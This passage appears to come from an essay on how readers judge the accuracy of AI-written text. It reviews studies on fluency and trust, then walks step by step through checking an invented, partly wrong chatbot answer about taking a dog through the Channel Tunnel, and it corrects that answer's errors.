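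Spearing and colleagues describe a study in which people judged true tweets more quickly and accurately when AI had written them than when humans had, but were worse at spotting false tweets written by AI. Both results would follow if people were more inclined to believe AI tweets, true or false. The AI tweets may have been more believable because they were easier to read, or because they differed in some other way, such as sounding more confident.

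A direct test would present true and false claims in easy and hard versions, with the same length and confidence. If easy wording raised belief in true and false claims equally, it would increase trust without changing how well readers tell them apart. It could also help readers tell them apart, because someone who understands a sentence at once has more attention left to notice that it contradicts the one before.

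Until there is better evidence, making prose deliberately hard to read seems a bad remedy. Every sentence would take every reader more effort, and the experiment with coloured letters, the best evidence on ease alone, found a very small effect. It would be better to write plainly and make the claims easy to check.

### Checking one paragraph

Suppose a woman wants to drive to France with a dog that panics when left alone. She asks a chatbot how the Channel Tunnel works, and it gives this invented answer, with a link to the operator's website:

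> The Channel Tunnel makes travelling with a pet simple. It opened in 1994 and runs about 50 km between Folkestone and Calais. The car shuttle takes about 35 minutes, averaging 140 km/h. Drivers park on board, then move to a separate passenger carriage, leaving their pets safely in the car.

She could check it as follows:

1. Before reading the answer, she writes down her own guess, which is that people stay in their cars. The answer disagrees, so she has a reason to look further. Experiments give this step mixed support, and it helps only if she knows something about the subject.

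2. She picks out the claim her decision depends on, which is that the dog would be alone. The opening date doesn't matter to her. This step rests on the cost of checking everything and not on an experiment.

3. She looks for contradictions and does any easy sums. A train that covers 50 km in 35 minutes averages about 86 km/h, so the speed is wrong. (The shuttle's top speed is about 140 km/h.) The speed doesn't affect her plans, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with the rest. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, though the effect was modest.

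4. She opens the link and looks for a sentence that supports the claim about passengers. The page turns out to be about freight, and it is lorry drivers who travel in a separate carriage. The page for cars explains that people and their pets stay in the vehicle. This step has the best support, although the people who opened sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues chose to do so and may already have been more careful.

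5. She gives no credit for the confident tone or for the link she hasn't opened. Experiments show that such cues raise trust whether or not the answer is right, which doesn't prove that people can ignore them when they try.

If there were no link, she could ask the chatbot the same question several times. Contradictory answers would be a warning, but agreement would prove little, because a model that confuses cars with lorries may do so every time. Asking it to argue against its answer could also help, mainly by making her less ready to accept that answer. For this decision, phoning the operator would be safer.
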